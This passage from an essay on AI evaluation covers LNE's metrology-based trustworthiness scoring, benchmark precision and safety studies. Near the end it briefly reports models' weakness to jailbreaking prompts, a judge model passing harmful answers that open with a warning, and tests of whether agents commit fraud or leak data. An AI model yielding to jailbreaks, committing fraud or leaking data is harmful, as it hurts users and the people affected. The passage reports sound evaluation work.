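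The tester also has to choose d and δ. Mattioli and colleagues mention a small square on a stop sign, which can fool a network even though people can still read the sign. The square is a huge alteration if d is the largest change to any one pixel, but a small one if d is the number of pixels changed. The paper also defines global robustness, which extends the requirement to a whole dataset and lets the answers differ by a small tolerance, but warns that this may be impossible to verify in practice.

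Explainability has no agreed scale. The 2023 paper calls it a qualitative attribute and describes three families of techniques. Visualisation shows which parts of an image influenced the answer. Distillation imitates the network with a simpler model, such as a set of rules. Intrinsic methods build the explanation into the network itself. With all three, people still have to judge how good the resulting explanations are.

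Awadid and colleagues list several metrics for this, including fidelity, which applies when the explanation is a simple function g that imitates the model f near an input x:

F(f, g, Nₓ) = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²]

E is the average over inputs x′ drawn from Nₓ, the neighbourhood of x, so a perfect imitation scores zero. But an exact copy of the network would also score zero, even though it would explain nothing. Assessing usefulness requires a different method, such as asking users whether an explanation would improve their work.

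The review also gives two formulas for faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. One averages the fall in the model's predicted probability when a tester deletes the words that the explanation marks as important. The other is a correlation between −1 and 1. A score of 0.4 on one has no fixed relation to 0.4 on the other, so two laboratories could each report a number for explainability today but would have trouble comparing them.

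### Four steps to an overall score

Mattioli and colleagues combine the attributes using multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of methods for comparing options when each is better in some respects. They first build the tree, choosing attributes that suit the application and its stakeholders.

Next, they give each leaf of the tree a number. For an AI system that inspects welds, one leaf might be recall, the share of defective welds that it flags. Another might be precision in the machine-learning sense, the share of flagged welds that are defective. A manager who worries about defective welds leaving the factory will care most about recall.

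Some leaves already contain expert judgement. The paper scores how up to date a piece of data is as

timeliness = (1 − age / shelf life)ˢ

Experts choose both the shelf life and the exponent s, which sets how fast the score falls. Three-month-old data with a shelf life of a year scores 0.75 if s is 1, but 0.56 if s is 2.

The third step converts every number to a common scale from 0, where the property is absent, to 1, where the system fully satisfies the criterion. For example, if a factory can hardly accept an inspection system that misses one defect in ten, a recall of 0.9 might become 0.1.

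Averaging also assumes that equal steps on the scale are equally valuable, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee. The paper recommends MACBETH, a technique that builds a scale from stakeholders' judgments, given in words, of how much the difference between two levels matters.

The last step combines the converted scores:

u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

The system x has raw scores x₁ to xₙ on n attributes. Each utility function uᵢ converts xᵢ to the common scale, and the aggregation function F combines the converted scores into the overall score u(x). F must give 0 if all the converted scores are 0 and 1 if they are all 1, and a rise in one converted score must never reduce the overall score.

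The usual choice for F is a weighted sum. Suppose that, after conversion, system X scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on robustness, while system Y scores 0.6 on both. With equal weights, both get 0.6 overall, because X's high accuracy makes up for its low robustness. But someone who needs a weld-inspection system to keep working when the lighting changes may prefer Y.

Mattioli and colleagues call the weighted sum's assumption that criteria are independent a major limitation, and suggest the Choquet integral instead. This gives a value to every combination of attributes as well as to each one alone. Suppose that accuracy alone is worth 0.3, robustness alone is worth 0.3, and both together are worth 1. X reaches 0.3 on both attributes, which counts in full. Its further 0.6 is in accuracy alone, which counts at the lower rate:

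X: 0.3 × 1 + (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.48

Y: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Y now scores higher because the two attributes are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Rindone calls this synergy in a thesis on such methods. The opposite case is redundancy, where the attributes overlap and are worth less together than that sum. If each attribute alone were worth 0.7, X would score 0.72 and beat Y. If each were worth 0.5, the integral would give the same result as the equal-weight sum. The interaction depends on what the stakeholder values, so testers can't discover it by checking whether accurate systems also tend to be robust.

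Someone has to supply many more values for a general Choquet integral than for a weighted sum. With six attributes, the weighted sum needs five independent weights and the integral needs 62 values. With 20 attributes, the integral would need more than a million. The tree reduces this number because assessors can combine a few attributes within each branch and then combine the branches.

### Preferences and measurement

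One objection is that such a total reflects what stakeholders want and is therefore not a measurement. In the example, two panels could accept the same test results for X and Y but rank the systems in opposite orders, because one panel values each attribute alone at 0.3 and the other at 0.7. The total is therefore not reproducible in the metrologist's sense, since it depends on who chose the values.

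The 2023 paper does not really dispute the point, and describes the function u as "a numerical representation of the preferences of the stakeholders". The method can be defended on the grounds that it makes those preferences explicit. A manager who chooses X over Y by instinct also weighs accuracy against robustness, but nobody else can inspect the weights. With a written formula, a critic can change a weight from 0.3 to 0.7 and see how this affects the result.

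This is a good defence of the method as an aid to decisions, but the total is still not a measurement. Metrologists already separate measuring a bag of sugar from deciding whether it meets a legal limit. Similarly, a laboratory can report each attribute's score with its uncertainty, and the stakeholders can apply their own formula. The formula also shows where better testing would help most. In the Choquet example, an error of 0.1 in X's robustness score would change X's total by 0.07, while the same error in its accuracy score would change the total by only 0.03.

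Explicit preferences help outsiders only if they are published. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) argues that weights and aggregation rules depend on the context and the designer, so providers should declare and justify them in a standard format that regulators can audit.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) derives a single score by sampling the preferences users might have instead of committing to one set. On two large sets of tests for language models, this method did better than averaging and than Pareto optimality, which discards a system only if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Pareto optimality would keep both X and Y, since each is better on one attribute. Sampling can rank one above the other, but someone still has to decide which preferences to sample and how often.

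### The welding challenge and later work

In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described the aggregation step as "work in progress". The same eight people also wrote *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The preface *AITA* (Braunschweig, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) shows that they had presented this paper at a symposium in March 2023, so it is better read as a companion paper about identifying attributes and ways to assess them than as a sequel.

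*Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), which has no LNE author, continued the work on aggregation by applying tropical algebra to robustness, uncertainty and monitoring. This form of arithmetic replaces addition with taking the larger or smaller of two numbers, and replaces multiplication with addition.

A 2025 competition for weld-inspection software shows the method in use, although its rules, published on Confiance.ai's site as *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, do not mention LNE. The rules weight six attributes: performance (0.3), robustness (0.25), recognising unusable images (0.2), uncertainty (0.15), coping with new types of weld (0.05) and coping with gradual changes in the images (0.05). The performance score includes penalties of 3,000 points for approving a defective weld and 30 for rejecting a good one, whereas the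 ROSE weeding competition gave both kinds of confusion the same penalty.

To test robustness, the organisers blurred the images, changed their brightness, rotated them by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 20 pixels. They then measured how well the software classified welds as these changes increased. Unlike local robustness, this measure requires correct answers as well as stable ones. A program that approves every weld satisfies the local robustness formula perfectly but gets a very low total score in the competition.

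The organisers checked their scale with imaginary entries. A perfect entry scores 100, one with roughly 3% errors scores about 90, and one that always answers "unknown" scores about 10. These scores give some meaning to the numbers between them, a little like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. But after a warm-up round, the organisers also used imaginary entries to adjust the weights. The weights therefore reflect what the organisers considered a sensible ranking as well as what a factory needs.

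The final score is a weighted mean rather than a Choquet integral, so a strong attribute can compensate for a weak one. An entry with zero for robustness and full marks for everything else would still get 75 out of 100. The organisers could have prevented this with a minimum score for each attribute. Delaborde's 2022 toolbox included such thresholds alongside scores and test methods.

In 2022, Delaborde planned to define an overall trustworthiness score, test it on Confiance.ai's industrial cases and pass the results to an international standards committee on AI. Her October 2024 slides list separate measurement challenges but no overall score. Thales researchers led much of the work on aggregation, but Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026) still treats scoring separate attributes as the usual approach.

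Confiance.ai's tools are now part of the open-source collection of the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit launched in 2025. LNE joined the association that year and announced that it would lead a working group with IRT SystemX on the obstacles to evaluating and approving intelligent systems. LNE lists this under its work with the defence industry, where approvals may have to cover robots that choose their own routes as well as cameras that inspect welds.

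## How the approach differs from benchmark leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard is a published ranking of systems by those scores. People mostly consult leaderboards to find out which model is ahead. A certifier has to decide whether a system is reliable enough to install, and its rank is not enough to settle that. The best of ten weld-inspection systems may still be too unreliable, and in another group of ten the top five may all be good enough.

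Government inspectors de Mercey and Pillet (2025) write in *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* that LNE positions itself as a trusted third party for AI. LNE's staff criticise AI evaluation in general and do not name leaderboards, so some contrasts in this table are inferences from how they run their tests.

| | Typical leaderboard | LNE's approach | Basis for LNE's column |
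|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranking systems | Showing whether a system suits a use | Inferred from Delaborde's case for certification |
| Who runs the test | The leaderboard's operator, sometimes the developer | A laboratory independent of the developer | LNE's position, according to de Mercey and Pillet |
| Who holds the test data | Often everyone, sometimes only the operator | Someone other than the developer | Stated by Avrin in his proposal for reference databases |
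| Operating domain | Usually left to the reader | Defined for each application | Raised by Delaborde, who asks how to define it |
| Conditions recorded | Model version and some settings | Weather, light, soil and so on | Inferred from the ROSE weeding competition |
| Uncertainty | Often missing | Required in principle, but missing for ROSE's robots | Stated by Delaborde and Fischer |

Who holds the data matters because developers who can see the test items may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then partly reflects memorization. This could not happen with ROSE's images, which did not exist until the robots drove along the row. A leaderboard's operator can get similar protection by keeping the test items secret.

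The contrast in purpose is less sharp than the table suggests, since ROSE was itself a competition.

### Benchmarks as measuring instruments

Google researchers Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo made an early case, independently of LNE, for applying metrology to benchmarks. In *Metrology for AI* (2019), they argued that a benchmark is a measuring instrument, so its users should report its precision and its resolution, the smallest difference it can detect. They observed that researchers very often compared two systems on a dataset with human labels without checking whether the dataset could detect a difference as small as the one between the systems. Like Avrin, they drew on "soft metrology", by which they meant measuring properties that depend on human perception, such as taste.

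WS353, for example, is a set of 353 pairs of English words. At least 13 people rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. To test an AI system, researchers usually have it score the same pairs, then calculate the rank correlation between its scores and the average human ratings. The correlation is 1 if the system and the people put the pairs in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

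The raters disagreed a lot. The pair "precedent" and "antecedent" averaged 6.04, but some people rated it 9.5 and others 0. Across all pairs, the standard deviation averaged 1.7 points.

Welty and colleagues then collected the ratings again from 50 new people, using the original instructions. The new averages had a correlation of 0.87 with the old ones, but the ratings for some pairs changed drastically. The rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Many of the largest changes involved famous names, probably because the news had changed. The benchmark's reference values had drifted, which someone using only the original file would not have noticed.

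To estimate the resolution, the team showed raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. These direct comparisons agreed with the original WS353 ratings 95% of the time only when the two pairs' ratings differed by at least 1.8 points. About 46% of all comparisons between word pairs fall below that threshold, which makes much of the ranking that systems are supposed to reproduce arbitrary.

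Four published systems had correlations of 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841 with the average ratings. When the team calculated the correlation with each rater separately, the systems' averages ranged only from 0.498 to 0.562, with standard deviations above 0.1. No two systems differed significantly, and the team concluded that WS353 cannot distinguish between the four.

That conclusion is too strong. A single rater's ratings are much noisier than the average of 13 raters, and the usual metric uses the average. The paper's significance test also treats the systems' results as independent, although the same raters supplied the reference for all four. Much of the noise would cancel in a paired comparison, as it does when two systems take the same 400 test items. The four systems also ranked in the same order when the team tested them against two new sets of ratings.

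But the scores fell so much that the worst system on the original ratings scored higher than the best one on the second new set. The order also changed when the team switched to a metric based on the distances between word pairs, with the system that had come second scoring 0.742 and the former leader 0.651. The ranking was therefore more sensitive to the choice of metric than to the choice of raters, which an error bar covering only the raters would not have shown.

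### Conditions and repetition

A benchmark score can depend heavily on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

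ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has published more detail about an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, a model in the standard setup can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The testers ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup:

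| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns can be correct, like the steel rod's lengths at two temperatures, but no single correction would convert one into the other, because the difference between the setups is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 points at low effort. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted setup to show how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. A company choosing a product probably cares more about the adapted setup, if it will use the same one.

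The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming the setup. That score is the highest of the six in that column, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate performance. The exaggeration can't be large here, because all six are within about three points of one another. But ARC Prize doesn't report the scores' uncertainty, so a reader can't tell whether high effort is really better than maximum effort. ARC Prize now labels both setups on its leaderboard, which shows that a leaderboard can record test conditions if its operator chooses to.

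Repetition also matters because a model that answers a question correctly once may not do so consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

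Random errors can cause a large gap between the two figures. If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly and its errors are random, it will get the same question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). If it instead always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will score 97% however often the tester repeats them. The exam's rules differ from this example, but a single run can't distinguish between the two cases.

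The overall score could still be very repeatable. If errors were purely random, the single-try score on 544 questions would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, so the leaderboard would look stable even though the individual answers were not. Someone who relies on the model for the same task every day needs to know whether those answers are stable. Repeating a test therefore measures both the precision of the score and the reliability of the system, and testers should report the two separately.

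### LNE's work on leaderboards and joint studies

LNE also helps to build leaderboards. As part of INESIA, it contributed to the Open LLM French Leaderboard, an open-source platform that compares how well large language models suit the French language and culture, according to LNE's 2025 activity report. The report gives no scores or uncertainties and does not explain what LNE contributed. The leaderboard's public code, le-leadboard's *OpenLLMFrenchLeaderboard*, has 28 contributors and began as a copy of a Turkish leaderboard, which shows how little work it can take to start one.

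LNE took part in a larger study by the international network of AI safety institutes, to which Delaborde contributed. The study, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were as safe in nine other languages as in English. The full test had 699 prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The main metric was the acceptability rate, the percentage of answers that were relevant and did not enable harm. People and a third language model judged the answers separately so that the team could compare their judgments.

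The average acceptability rates were 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the study does not reveal which model had which rate. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and jailbreaking was their weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. The judge model's ratings differed from the human ratings on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 8.3% in French. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge model rated as acceptable.

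The main findings do not include uncertainty intervals. A rate of 85% on 699 prompts would have an expanded sampling uncertainty of about 2.7 points, and a rate of 50% on the 251 jailbreaking prompts would have one of about 6 points. A gap as large as the one for jailbreaking in Japanese is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of a point or two between languages could be. Comparisons between languages are probably somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because the prompts are translations of one another.

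The results also come from a single run in each language. Vij and colleagues had tried three runs in English and two in Japanese beforehand and considered them consistent enough, but they recommend several runs in every language next time. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently on slightly different computer systems, a small check on reproducibility in the metrological sense.

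The Cantonese part of the study shows that a reference value can depend on location. One prompt was meant to tempt the models into helping violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The translators had written the prompts for Hong Kong, but the evaluators judged the answers by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016 and the request therefore involved no violation.

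Delaborde also contributed to a follow-up on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 158 tasks that tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Thirteen came from a benchmark that the French participants contributed. The team wrote simulated tools by hand instead of having a language model imitate them, because a language model might have returned different results each time. The team could therefore compare agents across languages under the same conditions, but the tests were somewhat less realistic.

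The pass rate in that study is the number of tasks that human evaluators marked "pass", divided by the total number of tasks. Evaluators could also mark a task "NA", for example if a technical failure made it impossible to judge. Taken literally, the formula includes NA tasks in the total, so a crash lowers an agent's safety score even though nothing unsafe happened. The rate of disagreement between human and AI judges excludes them. Readers can notice this difference because Seah and colleagues state both formulas.

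ARCHER is closer to LNE's earlier competitions. The European Defence Fund finances this five-year project, which compares language systems for military use from three European consortia. The systems transcribe recordings, read text in images, translate, and identify topics or situations. LNE helps set the evaluation criteria and analyses the results. Olivier Galibert, who runs the project at LNE, said in LNE's 2025 research report that his team had defined indicators that sum up performance on complex tasks in a few figures.

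Such a summary is useful to a defence ministry comparing three suppliers, but it can hide the cause of a failure. If a system misidentifies the topic of a foreign radio message, the fault may lie in the transcription, the translation or the final classification. Scoring each step separately would show which one to fix. METRICS similarly tested robots' abilities separately as well as together. LNE held a dry run in 2025 and planned the first real phase for 2026. Its research report, written before that phase, has no scores or uncertainties. LNE has also developed a protocol it calls an "oracle" to explore how people and the systems interact.

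### Costs, benefits and demand

Leaderboards are fast and open. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winning score on an older benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. At that pace, a test that takes a laboratory three years to develop may be too easy by the time it is ready. The winning programs are open source and run offline, so other people can repeat the tests.

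Leaderboards cost readers little, but running the benchmarks can be expensive. Each of the twelve GPT-6 Astra results in the table above cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 to obtain. LNE has different expenses, including the LE.IA Immersion facility, which cost about €1.5 million, and the separate scenarios and reference values that each new type of product needs.

LNE's customers pay for a test of their own system in conditions like their own, although this depends on the facility. In LE.IA Simulation, LNE can simulate a robot's movements and vary its surroundings millions of times, but this tests only the algorithm. De Mercey and Pillet point out that it leaves out the control loop and the time the robot takes to process data. A robot that reacts too slowly could therefore do well in the test.

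Results from tailored tests are also harder to compare. Two factories that each commission a test will get figures for different welds under different lighting. LNE may partly solve this in LE.IA Action, where some of the obstacles and handles used to test robots could resemble those of NIST, the American metrology institute. It would make sense for most buyers to draw up a shortlist from a leaderboard and pay for tailored tests of only those systems.

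Few companies have paid for LNE's AI work so far. The inspectors describe LNE as at a crossroads in AI, with dynamic research but commercial returns that are slow to arrive. AI research brought in €1.153 million through 19 contracts in 2024, which was €120,000 more than in 2023 but less than 2% of LNE's operating income. Commercial AI work stalled that year after public contracts ended and LNE could not replace them. By comparison, LNE's largest contract of any kind is with the interior ministry, which pays about €2 million a year for checks on breathalysers.

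The breathalyser contract suggests that demand for AI tests might come from customers who, like the police, need results that will stand up in court. The EU's AI Act could create a similar need, but the inspectors found that the upheaval in regulation had left companies uncertain, especially small ones, and was not yet good for business.

LNE is preparing for that demand mainly through work for public authorities. In April 2025 it joined the group of evaluators at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, to help harmonise test methods. It is also one of six partners in NoLeFa-84, a Commission-funded project to set up testing for the authorities that check products on the market. LNE develops the evaluation tools and chooses the case studies used to validate them. In another European project, LLMs4EU, it co-leads the creation of a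 network of test centres for language models.

LNE belongs to three European networks, for health, smart cities and food production, through which companies can already get subsidised tests. The subsidies make it hard to tell how many of them would pay the full price. At the time of the inspection, LNE was reviewing its AI strategy and planned to keep looking for customers for LE.IA Immersion.
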